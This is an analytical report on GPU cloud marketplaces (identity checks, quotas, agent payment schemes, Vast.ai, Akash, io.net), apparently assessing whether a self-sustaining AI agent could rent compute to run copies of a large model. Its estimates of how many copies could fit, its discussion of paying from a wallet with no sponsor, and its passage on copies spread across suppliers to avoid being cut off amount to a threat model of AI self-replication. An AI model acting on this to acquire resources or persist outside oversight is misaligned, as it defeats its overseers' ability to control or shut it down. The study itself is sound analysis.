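The ratings are for professionals who rent clusters, and they can mislead anyone with other needs. OVHcloud and Hetzner, two of Europe's best-known hosting companies, are both rated "Underperforming", as is Akamai's Linode, although many businesses run ordinary servers with these companies for years. A host can get this grade because it lacks recent GPUs or a security certificate that corporate buyers demand, so the grade alone doesn't prove that its machines are unreliable. The same caution applies to the open markets, where Vast.ai is rated Bronze and Akash and Aethir are rated "Underperforming".

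Some of the criteria would matter less to an agent than to a company. An agent with one server has no use for software that schedules jobs across hundreds of machines. Interruptions would matter a great deal, and so would security if the agent kept the keys to its money on the server. The grades are also more than a year old. SemiAnalysis is retesting every provider for version 3.0, according to its *GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System*.

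### What a new customer has to provide

Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure normally require a payment card and a phone code at sign-up. These prove little by themselves, but they let the cloud companies rely on identity checks already made by the bank that issued the card and, in many countries, by the phone company.

Large clouds also have a financial reason to be careful, because they usually bill after use and lose money if a customer disappears without paying. Criminals have targeted GPUs in particular, using stolen payment cards and hijacked accounts to mine cryptocurrency at the provider's or the account owner's expense.

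A customer with a working account may still be unable to rent a powerful GPU. The large clouds set quotas, which limit how many machines of each type an account can run, and the limit for data-centre GPUs often starts at zero. The customer has to request an increase for a particular type and region, and may have to explain what the machines are for. The provider can consider the account's payment history, which puts new customers at a disadvantage. Even with an approved increase, the customer may find no free machines in the region.

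Specialised GPU clouds often have fewer requirements for small orders. Many rent a single GPU or server to customers who have a card or buy credit in advance. Renting a cluster usually involves a sales team and a contract with a registered company, and the provider can check that the company exists and is able to pay.

A seller that takes prepayment in cryptocurrency doesn't risk an unpaid bill, so it has less reason to ask who the customer is. It may still ask in order to prevent abuse of its machines or comply with export controls on who may use advanced chips.

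### Letting software make the purchase

Payment companies have begun to support purchases by AI agents. In 2025, Visa and Mastercard announced schemes in which an agent pays with a token that replaces the card number and works only within limits the cardholder has approved. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, also from 2025, uses mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a user has authorised an agent to buy. A seller can check the mandate before accepting the order.

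These schemes let software complete a purchase that once needed a person at the keyboard. The account and the money still belong to the user, who can cancel the card or withdraw permission. The schemes help only agents with a sponsor, because an agent without one has no cardholder to give approval.

The x402 standard doesn't need a cardholder, because the program pays from a wallet. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase launched it in 2025 and set up a foundation to promote it that year with Cloudflare, which delivers and protects a large share of the world's websites.

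But x402 only handles the payment. A cloud company that accepts it can still require an account, a quota and a responsible customer before it starts a GPU server. Software can tick the box to accept a provider's terms, but under current law it can't be a party to the contract, so the provider has to look for a person or company behind it.

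## Vast.ai: a company-run marketplace for other people's GPUs

Vast.ai advertises its marketplace for use by AI agents as well as people. On its home page, *Rent GPUs*, the company describes a service where "AI agents autonomously design, procure, and optimize their own compute". A program can search the listings and start or stop a machine through the same interface that human developers use. Ramp, which tracks spending by more than 50,000 businesses, named Vast.ai a breakout vendor in March 2026 and classed it as "Agent hosting", according to Vast.ai's announcement, *Vast.ai Named Among Fastest Growing Vendors by Ramp and Brex* (2026). The businesses sponsor those agents by paying their bills.

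### From a supplier's machine to a renter's container

Suppliers range from people with one gaming PC to professional data centres. Each supplier passes an identity check, signs a hosting agreement and installs Vast.ai's software, according to the company's page for suppliers, *Turn Idle GPUs Into Revenue*. The supplier then sets an hourly price for the GPUs, prices for storage and internet traffic, and an end date for the offer. Customers can rent all or some of the GPUs in a machine, so one server may appear as several overlapping offers.

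When a renter accepts an offer, its terms become a contract that the supplier can't change. If a supplier offers a machine until 31 March and raises the price in January, anyone who rented before the increase keeps the old price until 31 March. The supplier also promises to keep the machine running until then.

Vast.ai tests the machines automatically and labels some of them "verified". Its guide *Understanding Verification* lists the criteria as uptime, configuration, speed on a benchmark called DLPerf, and renters' demand for that kind of machine. An unverified machine may therefore work well but contain an unpopular GPU. The company gives priority to data-centre GPUs and large groups of gaming cards, according to its guide to *verification stages*. A machine that its owner also uses for gaming or mining automatically fails, so owners of verified machines should rarely take them back for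 gaming. Vast.ai keeps monitoring verified machines and withdraws the label if it detects faults or abuse.

The company also influences which machines renters find. It has more than 10,000 listings, but a search shows only a small fraction of them, ordered by Vast.ai's ranking and partly by chance.

The renter usually gets sole use of the rented GPUs through a container, an isolated environment that shares the operating system of the supplier's machine. A few suppliers offer virtual machines, which have their own operating systems. Vast.ai charges by the second while the container runs, and charges for storage as long as the container exists. Suppliers' agreement with the company requires them to protect renters' data, but a person who controls a machine's operating system can usually read what a container on it stores.

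### Fixed prices and bids

An on-demand rental has a fixed price and lasts until the contract's end date, when the supplier can extend it or let it expire. An expired rental can't restart, and Vast.ai may delete its data after 48 hours, according to the company's guide to *instance types*. An agent running for months would need an offer with a distant end date or a supplier who kept extending the contract. Renters who pay in advance for longer rentals can get discounts of up to 50%.

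Interruptible rentals are cheaper, and renters bid for them. If an agent bids $0.20 an hour for a gaming card and another renter then bids $0.25, Vast.ai stops the agent's container and kills its running programs. The agent can raise its bid or wait for the other renter to leave. If a third renter takes the card at the on-demand price, no interruptible bid can win it back. On its *rental types* page, Vast.ai puts the saving at 50% to 80% and warns that a stopped rental may wait a long time to resume.

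A stopped rental keeps its files, but the renter can no longer use the machine. An agent running Kimi K3.1 Pro would have to wait for the machine or copy about 1.56 TB of weights to another one. According to the *August 2026 Product Update*, Vast.ai can now notify a renter's software directly when the renter loses a bid, so a program can respond without a person watching.

### One company controls every account

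Many people own the hardware, but one American company, Vast.ai Inc., runs the market. It is a Delaware corporation registered in California, according to a company post in the forum thread *Vast.ai*. Its *Data Processing Agreement* states that customers contract with the company. A program needs a key tied to a Vast.ai account even to search for machines through the interface documented in *search offers*.

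Vast.ai can therefore cut off a renter from every supplier at once by closing the renter's account. An agent might have copies on ten suppliers' machines in ten countries and still lose them all if it rented the machines through one account. A US court or regulator would also know which company to order to act. Vast.ai accepts cryptocurrency as well as cards, but it still controls the accounts, so the marketplace isn't permissionless even though its hardware supply is peer-to-peer.

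### Twenty thousand GPUs, but few large servers

In March 2026, Vast.ai reported nearly 20,000 GPUs in 5,000 machines from over 1,000 suppliers. The number of GPUs had grown 48% in a year, while the number of customers who paid in a given month had grown from under 1,000 to over 14,000. The number of GPUs per paying customer therefore fell from more than 13 to less than 1.5.

In August, the company announced that hundreds of B200s had joined the marketplace and that more would arrive through September. In October, its home page still gave the total as "20,000+" GPUs, and also listed 68 GPU types and more than 40 data centres. The total is a rounded marketing figure and may be out of date, but it doesn't suggest that supply kept growing as quickly as it had the year before.

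None of these totals separates gaming cards from data-centre GPUs. *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (Basu, 2026) reports about 2,000 "budget-tier" machines, with cards such as the RTX 3060 Ti and 3070, but gives no source for the count. If that count is right, about 40% of the machines have cards that mostly have too little memory for even Qwen3.8 27B, which fits on an RTX 4090.

### What suppliers ask for their machines

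Basu recorded prices on Vast.ai on 31 May, when cryptocurrency miners had pushed up demand for gaming cards. The overfeed.news price tracker, *GPU rental prices*, gives prices for 14 November. All prices are in dollars per GPU-hour.

| GPU | Lowest, May | Median, May | Offers, May | Lowest, Nov. | Typical, Nov. | Offers, Nov. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 64 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 30 |
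| RTX 4090 | 0.40 | 0.94 | 64 | – | – | – |
| RTX 5090 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 64 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 39 |
| A100 SXM | 0.67 | 1.14 | 20 | 0.38 | 0.80 | 11 |
| H100 SXM | 1.47 | 4.18 | 10 | 2.14 | 2.84 | 4 |

The November A100 figures are for the version with 40 GB of memory. Basu doesn't specify which version the May figures cover. Basu calls the May figures "spot prices" but doesn't say whether they are on-demand or interruptible prices.

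The search returned exactly 64 offers for each of three gaming cards, probably because it hit a results limit. Vast.ai's search interface lets users set one. If so, the medians for those cards describe only part of the market.

Eight H100s would have cost about $8,600 for a month of 730 hours at the lowest price in May, and about $24,400 at the median price. By November, these costs were $12,500 and $16,600. There were so few H100 offers on either date that a single supplier could have moved these prices considerably. The lowest offer may also have been for one GPU, and a renter who needed eight in one server might have had to pay much more. In Basu's figures for H100s and H200s together, only a quarter of offers cost $2.67 or less.

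Eight H100s have 640 GB of memory between them. They could run DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 8 bits per weight, with 88 GB left for the cache and software, but they have less than half the memory that Kimi K3.1 Pro needs.

Vast.ai is not especially cheap for the newest chips. Its typical H200 cost $4.61 an hour in November, the same as Sarı's median across 75 providers. Its typical B300 cost $10.63, compared with Sarı's $9.32, though there was only one B300 offer. At $10.63 each, eight B300s running Kimi K3.1 Pro would cost $85 an hour, or about $14,300 a week. The cheapest offers cost much less. One H200 was listed at $1.98 an hour, less than half the typical price.

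Gaming cards on Vast.ai are affordable and cost about the same as elsewhere. On 3 December, *Cloud GPU Rental*, a price tracker that earns commission on rentals, listed eight RTX 4090s on Vast.ai for $3.74 an hour, or $0.47 each, about a cent below Sarı's median of $0.48. The listing showed 384 GB of memory in total, twice what eight standard RTX 4090s have, so the cards may be modified or the listing may be wrong.

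All these trackers record asking prices, which can differ from what renters pay. *Robustness Evaluation of GPU Cloud Pricing Benchmarks under Incomplete Observations* (2026) makes this point about GPU marketplace data in general, and adds that a missing record doesn't prove that no machine was available. Renters also tend to take the cheap machines first, which leaves the more expensive ones listed. Basu rented several RTX 3090s for $0.17 to $0.28 an hour, below the median asking price of $0.34.

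Verified machines don't always cost more. In May, CCIR's *Vast.ai Observatory* (2026), another price tracker, found that a verified RTX 4090 cost about twice as much as one that had lost its verification, but that verified H100s could be cheaper than H100s that had lost theirs. Suppliers also charge for data leaving a machine, at rates from nothing to $50 per terabyte. At the top rate, sending the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro to another machine would cost $78.

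### Reliability

Nanos, Nishball and Patel tested the marketplace for SemiAnalysis' ClusterMAX ratings and reported the results in *Vast.ai*. Vast.ai disclosed that their first machine was in Czechia but not which company ran it, which the testers could only guess from its internet address. The machine worked, though they had to configure it by hand to get ordinary command-line access. It was a container, so they couldn't use the standard software for running one job across several servers. Vast.ai arranges clusters of linked servers on request, but the testers were unable to try one.

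They concluded that reliability and performance are unpredictable and that renters are "rolling the dice" each time. Their review doesn't give a failure rate, and the one machine they describe in detail worked, so the conclusion rests mainly on how such marketplaces operate, where each machine depends on a different supplier's equipment and care. The warning is still sensible for a renter who doesn't know who owns the machine.

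Vast.ai gives each machine a reliability score as a guide to quality. A new machine starts at 60%, and a stable one typically reaches 90% within a few days. Vast.ai penalises lower-earning machines less for going offline, so two machines with the same score may have been offline for different lengths of time. For verification, the company favours machines with uptime of at least 99.99%, which allows just over four minutes offline a month.

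Independent measurements cover whether machines are available to rent. *Deadline-Aware Online Scheduling for LLM Fine-Tuning with Spot Market Predictions* (2025) records the number and price of A100s on Vast.ai every half hour for ten days. The number available rose and fell, and the paper describes supply within any one region as unreliable because it was often small. It doesn't measure how often running rentals failed.

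The cost of a failure depends heavily on the replacement machine's internet connection. CCIR found that Vast.ai machines in people's homes have connections of about 1 Gbit/s, while those in data centres have several times that. An agent that lost its copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro and had to download the weights to eight new B300s at $85 an hour would pay about $310 at 1 Gbit/s, or about $48 at 10 Gbit/s, to transfer and load the model before producing any tokens.

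### How many copies of a large model would fit

The table uses the November listings to estimate roughly how many copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro could run on Vast.ai at once. It assumes that every offer was for a separate, complete server with eight GPUs, or four for the GB200. This probably makes the estimate too high, since some offers were probably for single GPUs and others may have overlapped. The number of GPUs per copy is based on set-ups that engineers have reported for the model, assuming the GB200 needs the same number as the B200.

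| GPU | Offers | GPUs at most | GPUs per copy | Copies at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| B200 | 9 | 72 | 16 | 4 |
| GB200 | 8 | 32 | 16 | 2 |
| H200, both versions | 23 | 184 | 16 | 11 |
| H100, SXM and NVL | 11 | 88 | 32 | 2 |
| Total | 52 | 384 | | 20 |

All but one of these 20 copies would need at least two servers joined by a fast network. Offers from different suppliers can't be combined like this, and an agent would have to ask Vast.ai to arrange a cluster. Without that help, the agent could run one copy if the only B300 offer was for a full server, and otherwise none. The heavily compressed 2-bit version is less capable but would fit on a single server of eight H200s, B200s or B300s, so up to 33 offers could have held a copy of it.

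The tracker may have missed some offers. CCIR counted 1,762 offers for 12 types of GPU in May, almost 150 per type, far more than overfeed.news found for any of the GPUs above. The listings also leave out machines that other customers were already renting. If "hundreds" of B200s means between 200 and 900, they could hold 12 to 56 copies, provided that all of them were free and in linked pairs of servers. If, for illustration, a tenth of Vast.ai's 20,000 GPUs were H200s, they could hold 125 copies under the same conditions. Both estimates are upper limits, and an agent looking for machines on an ordinary day would find far fewer available.

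Smaller models fit on many more of the machines offered. Each of the 52 offers in the table could hold a copy of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, provided the offer was for a full server. Qwen3.8 27B needs only one RTX 3090, 4090 or 5090, and the capped search in May alone returned 192 offers for those cards.

An agent running Kimi K3.1 Pro would also stand out among Vast.ai's customers. Vast.ai's revenue passed $1 million a month for the first time in early 2026. If that figure includes everything renters paid, the average paying customer spent roughly $70 a month. Eight B300s at November's typical price would cost about $62,000 a month, almost 900 times as much.

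## Akash: an auction for computing run on a blockchain

Akash tries to run a computing marketplace without a company like Vast.ai controlling every account. It records orders, rentals and payments on a blockchain, a public ledger that many independently owned computers maintain together. The American company Overclock Labs launched the network in 2020 and still leads its development, but renters can deal with the blockchain directly from a cryptocurrency wallet. Suppliers don't need anyone's approval either, according to *Akash Network*, a review by the newsletter Own Your Mind, which holds the network's token, AKT.

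### From a published request to a running container

Suppliers on Vast.ai post prices and renters choose among them. Akash uses a reverse auction, in which the renter posts a job and suppliers compete for it. Akash Network's *How does the Marketplace work?* describes the sequence:

1. The renter publishes a specification on the blockchain, with the hardware the job needs and the price and terms on offer.
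2. Suppliers that want the job bid for it. Each puts down a deposit and gets it back when the bid closes.
3. The renter accepts a bid, and the blockchain records a lease.
4. The renter sends the supplier a manifest, a file that names the software to run, and the supplier starts that software in a container.

The blockchain only keeps the records, and all the renter's software runs on the supplier's machines. The supplier learns what that software is only after winning the auction.

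Akash deducts rent from the renter's deposit with each new block, roughly every six seconds. In an example from Akash Network's *Deployments & Lifecycle*, a renter deposits $5, runs a container for 5,000 blocks (about 8.3 hours), pays $4.25 and gets $0.75 back. If the deposit runs out, the container stops at once. The renter has to publish a new deployment to start again, according to Akash Network's *Providers & Leases*. An agent that topped up its deposit a few minutes late might have to copy its model's weights to a different supplier.

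### What a supplier can refuse

No single company can stop a renter from publishing a job or paying for a lease. Akash's blockchain is run by about 100 validators, the operators who add transactions to the ledger (Daodu, 2026, *Akash Network Is Moving Its AI Cloud From Its Own Blockchain*). If one validator leaves out a renter's transaction, another can include it.

However, validators can act together. During a spam attack in March 2025, the developers and validators changed transaction fees within hours, as Javed reports in *Akash*, the network's own review of that year. Token holders can also replace the blockchain. On 2 November 2026, they finished voting to move AKT to Solana, a much larger blockchain, with 97.3% in favour. Daodu notes that moving the marketplace needs a second vote, which has no date. If the marketplace moved, publishing and paying would depend on Solana's validators.

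Many customers never use the blockchain directly. They rent through Akash Console, a website where they can pay by card and the operator manages a wallet for them. An agent that rented this way would again depend on one company's willingness to serve it.

A job runs only if a supplier chooses to bid on it, and the winning supplier can end the lease later. Akash Network's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives a crashing container as one possible reason, and a supplier may also have rules about what it will host. The renter gets the unused deposit back but has to find another machine. A June 2026 upgrade gave suppliers another way to reclaim their hardware besides closing a lease immediately.

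Renters created 3,135,110 deployments in 2025, but suppliers and renters agreed only 126,025 new leases, about 4% as many, compared with 22% in 2024. Javed reads the jump in deployments as a sign that AI agents were starting many short jobs, but the number of leases rose by only 2%. The spam attack may account for much of the gap between deployments and leases. Some renters probably also received no bids, or none they liked.

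### The token change of March 2026

Akash once accepted only AKT, whose price swings made payment awkward for renters. It later also accepted a dollar stablecoin. Revenue grew, but AKT holders wanted renters to have a reason to buy AKT, and renters now had little reason to do so.

Since 23 March 2026, Akash has used a system called burn-mint equilibrium. Akash Network's *Burn Mint Equilibrium On Akash* specifies how it works. A renter's payment goes into AKT, and the system takes that AKT out of circulation ("burns" it) and issues the renter the same value in ACT, a credit pegged to the dollar. The renter can spend ACT only on computing and can't transfer it to anyone. When rent falls due, the system destroys the ACT and pays the supplier in AKT at that day's price. If a renter spends $D$ dollars, the number of AKT in existence changes by

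$$\Delta = D\left(\frac{1}{P_{\text{settle}}} - \frac{1}{P_{\text{mint}}}\right)$$

$P_{\text{mint}}$ is the price of AKT when the renter buys credit, and $P_{\text{settle}}$ is the price when the supplier is paid. A renter who buys $1,000 of credit at $1.14 burns 877 AKT. If the price then rises to $1.50, the supplier receives 667 AKT and the total supply of AKT shrinks by about 210. If it falls to $0.90, the supplier receives 1,111 AKT and the total supply grows by 234. If the price stays the same, the total supply doesn't change, apart from a small conversion charge.

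By the formula, spending on Akash permanently reduces the supply of AKT only when the price rises between the two dates. *What Burn-Mint Equilibrium Means for Akash* (Javed, 2026) says that every dollar spent does so. Spending does keep some AKT out of circulation while renters hold unused credit.

The change keeps prices in dollars for renters but adds one new way for payment to fail. The system divides the value of the AKT it has set aside by the credit renters hold, and it stops issuing new credit if this ratio falls below 0.90. Existing leases continue to pay out, and the specification includes a fallback that would let renters pay in AKT directly. Own Your Mind put the ratio at about 2.4 in the spring, so AKT would have had to lose more than 60% of its value, with credit unchanged, to trigger the halt.

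### Do rents cover the new tokens?

Akash also creates AKT independently of rentals, to reward the people who secure the blockchain and to fund a community pool that token holders control. This token emission can reach 8% of the supply a year. Based on Own Your Mind's figures of about 290 million AKT in existence and a price of $0.507, the maximum is 23 million new AKT a year, worth $11.8 million. Renters were spending at a rate of about $1.05 million a year, or 9% of that amount. Nearly all of the rent goes to suppliers, because the March upgrade abolished the network's cut.

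The review estimates that burning reduces the effective growth in supply from 8% to about 7.1%, which probably overstates the effect. Its "net burn" of 5,500 to 6,200 AKT a day was worth roughly $2,800 to $3,100, about the same as renters' total spending of about $2,900 a day. The figure therefore seems to include all the AKT burned through renters' payments, without subtracting what the system must later create to pay suppliers. Own Your Mind's *Compute providers are climbing the stack* (2026) found in June that burning still offset only a fraction of emission.

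### How much of the hardware is in use

Estimates of Akash's GPU utilisation range from a third to more than four fifths. Javed gives an average of 60% for 2025. Overclock Labs' *PIP3.5 — GPU Capacity Maintenance via Provider Incentive Program* lists utilisation by model for nearly the same period, with 59% for the H100, 57% for the H200, 62% for the A100 and 56% for the RTX 4090. An announcement for a talk at ICML, a machine-learning conference, credits Akash's founder Greg Osuri with achieving about 70% across mixed hardware. BlockEden.xyz's *Decentralized Compute for AI* gives a figure of over 80% heading into 2026.

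The highest figure is the least credible. BlockEden.xyz also reports $3.36 million of computing a month in the third quarter of 2025, which is more than the $3.15 million Akash reports for the whole year. The two company figures agree and come from people who have access to the records, though those people have an interest in the result.

The research company Messari measured a much smaller and less used market in the first quarter of 2026. TokenPost's *Akash Activates Burn-Mint Model to Link Compute Demand With AKT Value* summarises its report. On average, Akash had 58 active suppliers and 334 GPUs, with 84 in use. Messari gives utilisation as 33.7%, but 84 is 25% of 334, so it must calculate the percentage some other way. GPU capacity had fallen by 57.5%, from about 790 the quarter before. Akash's "1,000+ GPUs" for 2025 therefore looks more like a peak or a running total than the number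 available to rent at the end of that year.

This happened during the GPU shortage on the mainstream clouds. MEXC's *AKT After the AI Rally* (2026) suggests several possible causes, including that GPU owners had found better opportunities elsewhere. Prices support that explanation. Overclock Labs was budgeting $1.50 an hour for H100s on Akash, while the one-year contract price that SemiAnalysis tracks reached $2.35 in March. An owner who could get the contract price would have earned 57% more by leaving. It is harder to explain why so many of the remaining GPUs were idle. Perhaps they were models that few people wanted, or renters had trouble getting them to work.

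### Checking the size against the money

Rental spending gives a second estimate of the market's size that doesn't depend on counting GPUs. Javed reports that daily fees reached a record of just over $13,000 in February 2025. These fees are the whole rent, not just the network's share of it. The review's table lists 126,025 new leases at an average fee of $25.03, which comes to $3.15 million, the same amount it gives for renters' total spending that year.

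The table converts this spending into the number of H100s it would pay for around the clock at $1.50 an hour each. The figures for the last two periods come from Messari.

| Period | Rental spending per day | H100s it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Record day, February 2025 | $13,000 | 361 |
| Average day in 2025 | $8,643 | 240 |
| Average day, October to December 2025 | $5,006 | 139 |
| Average day, January to March 2026 | $2,814 | 78 |

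Renters also paid for cheaper GPUs and for machines with no GPU, so these figures are not counts of actual H100s. Still, the last row is close to the 84 GPUs that Messari found in use, which makes both measures more believable. At the median prices of November 2026, renters' total spending on Akash in the first quarter would have run one and a half copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro for that whole quarter.

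Daodu repeats Akash's claim that spending hit an all-time high in that same quarter. The claim probably comes from *Akash Network*, the network's report on the quarter, in which Javed reports "an all-time high of $5 million in compute spend". The $5 million is the total spent since the network began, which can never fall. Spending during the quarter itself fell by 45%.

### Who pays for the best GPUs

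Akash's most powerful hardware depends on subsidies. Early in 2026, Overclock Labs requested money from the community pool to help pay for year-long contracts on 24 H100s, 64 H200s and 32 A100s, and warned that the network would otherwise lose high-demand GPUs as older contracts expired. Token holders approved funding to support GPU capacity that quarter, according to TokenPost. These 120 GPUs equaled more than a third of the network's average capacity at the time.

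The contracts cost $1.67 million, more than renters were spending on the entire network in a year. Rent from the GPUs may recover part of that, and unused incentive money has gone back to the pool before. But the pool gets half of all newly issued AKT, so the network is keeping these machines available by issuing new tokens. If the price of AKT fell far enough, the pool would no longer cover their cost.

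The arrangement also weakens the claim that no company controls the market. Overclock Labs, a Delaware company, says it has brought over 1,100 high-end GPUs to Akash through these programmes. Anyone can still publish a job, but an agent that needed H200s would be looking for suppliers that Overclock Labs had recruited and was paying.

If the 64 H200s were in linked pairs of eight-GPU servers, they could hold four copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro. At the average utilisation for H200s, about 27 would be free at any time, enough for one copy if 16 of them made up a linked pair. Fast links between servers are also new to Akash. Overclock Labs' funding request, *Core Engineering*, lists support for InfiniBand, a common type of data-centre network, among the work of the second quarter of 2026.

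### A failed attempt to rent, and what has changed since

SemiAnalysis tested Akash for the November 2025 ClusterMAX ratings but never got a machine. In *Akash Network*, Nanos, Nishball and Patel describe a site with "a supposed 64 active providers" and what looked like many gaming cards. They asked for a single H200 and couldn't get one, or an H100 either. They then tried an older AMD chip and two gaming cards, and gave up after a few hours without a bid for an RTX 4090. They concluded that Akash was basically not ready for any workload.

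High demand probably explains the missing H200, since Overclock Labs reports that peak use of its best GPUs passed 95%. The missing gaming card is harder to explain, because on average 44% of RTX 4090s were idle. The testers may have offered too little or asked for a configuration that nobody had, but their review doesn't give the details. One team's attempt can't establish how often requests fail, but it does show that a GPU listed on Akash isn't guaranteed to be available, because a supplier must first bid on the renter's request. Nanos and colleagues thought that Akash could quickly rise to Bronze or Silver if it fixed its worst problems.

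Other users have had more success. Javed cites Envision Labs, which rents more than a dozen A100s and H100s on Akash and adjusts the number to its customers' demand. AkashGuard, a winning project at a February 2026 hackathon, is a closer parallel to a self-sustaining agent. It checks its services every 30 seconds. If it is more than 70% confident that it has diagnosed a failure, it automatically closes the deployment, publishes a new one, accepts a bid and waits until the replacement works. Javed reports this on Akash's behalf, and a hackathon demonstration does not show that the system can run for months, but it means that software has rented replacement machines on Akash by itself.

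Several upgrades since the test address Akash's weaknesses. Akash Network's *Akash Roadmap* records that automatic verification of suppliers' hardware, meant to replace manual checks by auditors, was ready in July 2026. Confidential computing, which uses features of the chip to hide a renter's data from the machine's owner, was ready the same month. This would matter to an agent with a wallet key on a rented machine. The roadmap lists a target date of 31 May for a system to warn renters of outages, but no completion date. In November, Overclock Labs' *Akash Unveils Akash Forwards, Bringing Commodity-Style Forward Trading to AI Compute* (2026) announced contracts that let renters secure GPUs in advance. None of this is evidence that an H200 is easier to get, and no one appears to have published a repeat of the SemiAnalysis test.

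Akash's strongest evidence of demand is AkashML, a managed service that runs open-weight models on the network's GPUs and sells the output. In early 2026, it was processing 1.7 billion tokens a day through OpenRouter, a site that passes developers' requests to competing inference companies, and Javed reports that it had overtaken Cloudflare there. At the $2 to $4 per million tokens that Akash quoted in 2025, this volume would bring in $3,400 to $6,800 a day, more than all rentals on the network brought in. So AkashML had probably reached that volume late in the quarter, or was charging much less. An agent needs the operator's permission to use AkashML, as with any other inference seller.

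The network is better supplied with ordinary computing. Messari counted 11,690 virtual processors on Akash in the first quarter, and renters used 2,420 of them. New leases rose by 27% even as revenue fell, and the average new lease brought in less than $6. In late March, a volunteer's service called Akash Agents began offering ready-made AI agents that run in small containers on Akash and buy inference from AkashML. TokenPost reports that the number of leases grew faster after the service opened.

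## io.net, Aethir and GPU.net: advertised GPUs and GPUs that can be rented

Most suppliers on Akash earn nothing until someone leases their hardware. Several other networks pay suppliers in tokens just for keeping a machine connected. These networks advertise far more GPUs than Akash does, but their totals are a poor guide to how many a customer can rent.

### Paid for being connected

GPU marketplaces usually create new tokens for every hour a device is online and penalise downtime, according to *Decentralized Compute Networks* (Carpinito, 2025), a report funded by io.net. io.net rents out GPUs from independent suppliers in 138 countries and has its own token, IO. From June 2024, it created a set number of IO tokens each hour and gave 95% to GPUs and 5% to ordinary processors, according to the *Overview* in its documentation. To get a share, a device had to be available and pass some tests,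 but it didn't need a customer.

Suppose an idle gaming card earns five cents an hour in tokens and uses two cents of electricity. Its owner profits even if nobody rents it. On Vast.ai, the same idle card would lose two cents an hour, and its owner would eventually disconnect it. The number of GPUs on a token network can therefore rise with the token's price even when rental demand doesn't.

Fake devices are even more profitable, because nobody has to buy or power them. If the total hourly token reward is fixed, each fake device also reduces what suppliers with real hardware earn.

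### The io.net spoofing incident of April 2024

In early 2024, before issuing its token, io.net ran a rewards programme for suppliers. Some people registered fake GPUs to claim a larger share of the rewards, a form of Sybil attack, in which one person poses as many. IO Content Hub's *Token and Reward Related News* describes how io.net's engineers sent heavy test jobs to suspicious devices and banned those that couldn't finish them.

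In mid-April, people tried to connect about 1.8 million fake GPUs to io.net, according to The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem*. Some were virtual GPUs, which software presented to the network as separate cards. Others existed only as entries that attackers used leaked user IDs to display on the explorer, io.net's public list of devices.

On 27 April, the former drug-company executive Martin Shkreli posted four different counts of io.net's GPUs, which Chainspot reproduces. Ahmad Shadid, io.net's founder and chief executive, responded the next day with a post-mortem. Protos' *Solana project CEO says ‘sybil attackers’ gamed metric hoping for airdrop* gives his figures.

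| What was counted | GPUs | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised total | 564,306 | Shkreli |
| Devices that passed io.net's first tests | 120,000 | Shadid |
| A total on the site that never changed | 69,415 | Shkreli |
| Real, active GPUs that could join a cluster | About 12,000 | Shadid |
| Devices listed on the explorer, counted by hand | 11,107 | Shkreli |
| GPUs on offer to a customer trying to rent | 7,648 | Shkreli |

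The final figure was about 2% of the advertised total and a tenth of the number that had passed the company's first tests, so the "verified" label was very unreliable for a time.

Some of the devices that dropped out may have been real. ABMedia's *io.net回應攻擊事件* (2024) reports that active connections fell from 600,000 to 10,000 after a security update, partly because honest suppliers had to restart and update their software before they could reconnect. io.net's chief strategy officer, replying to a post claiming that Shkreli might be launching a competing product, hinted that Shkreli had ulterior motives. But Shkreli's hand count and Shadid's final figure differ by less than 10%, even though the two men had reasons to bias the number in opposite directions.

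Customers also made little use of the real GPUs. One executive defended the network by pointing out that it served tens of thousands of compute hours a month. Even 100,000 hours a month would keep only 139 GPUs busy around the clock, about 1% of the 12,000.

### Making fakes unprofitable

Shadid resigned in June 2024, two days before the token launched. Under the rules that followed, a device qualified for an hour's reward if it had been online for the previous five hours and its owner had deposited IO tokens. The network tested the device's uptime and computing power again at the end of the hour. New devices also had to pass a 12-hour stress test, according to Own Your Mind's *io.net*. In July, the company stopped rewarding Threadrippers, which are powerful AMD processors, after reports that people were trying to fake them. It also planned supplier tiers based on identity checks, hardware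 quality and deposit size.

The deposit matters because no test catches everything. Suppose a fake device would earn $g$ in a day, a check exposes it that day with probability $p$, and its owner then loses a deposit of $L$. Faking loses money on average if

$$p > \frac{g}{g + L}$$

Li and colleagues build a more detailed condition of this kind into their metering system, so how often it spot-checks a supplier depends on how much that supplier could gain by lying.

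Without a deposit, $L$ is zero and the checks have to catch every fake. The minimum deposit on io.net is 200 IO per chip, worth about $23 at the spring 2026 price of $0.114 per IO. If a fake could earn $1 a day, a 4.2% daily chance of detection would be enough to make it unprofitable, provided io.net takes the deposit when it detects one.

These checks can show that a machine exists and can do arithmetic, but they don't show that anyone wants to rent it.

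### From 327,000 GPUs to 5,350

Søndergaard (2025) reports in *IO.net*, a review for the data company Nansen, that io.net had 327,000 verified GPUs by March 2025, up from 60,000 a year earlier. Only 5,350 of the 327,000, or 1.6%, were "cluster-ready". The 60,000 figure is doubtful because io.net found the following month that only about 12,000 GPUs were real and active.

Own Your Mind reports that an average of 6,720 verified GPUs were active on io.net each day in the first quarter of 2025. Own Your Mind calls this 2% utilisation, but the figure counts connected GPUs, not rented ones. It also holds Akash's token and recommends Akash over io.net, so it has a financial interest in the comparison. Still, Søndergaard's review, which is much more favourable to io.net, gives a similar number of usable GPUs.

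Customers used 7,111,360 compute hours in January 2025, according to Søndergaard, equivalent to 9,558 devices running all month. That is more than the number of active verified GPUs, so the total probably includes ordinary processors. Revenue averaged $64,000 a day that month, or about 28 cents per compute hour. An H100 cost around $2 an hour on such networks at the time, Carpinito reports, so most of the hours must have been on much cheaper hardware.

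For most of its history, io.net gave suppliers large token rewards relative to what customers spent. By October 2025, it had distributed 49 million IO to 101,000 devices, and customers had spent just over $20 million since the launch, according to SolanaFloor's *io.net Crosses $20 Million in Total Network Earnings*. That is about $200 in customer spending per device over 15 months. The tokens were worth more than this spending if their average price at distribution exceeded 41 cents. The price was about $1.08 in March 2025.

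### Revenue in 2026

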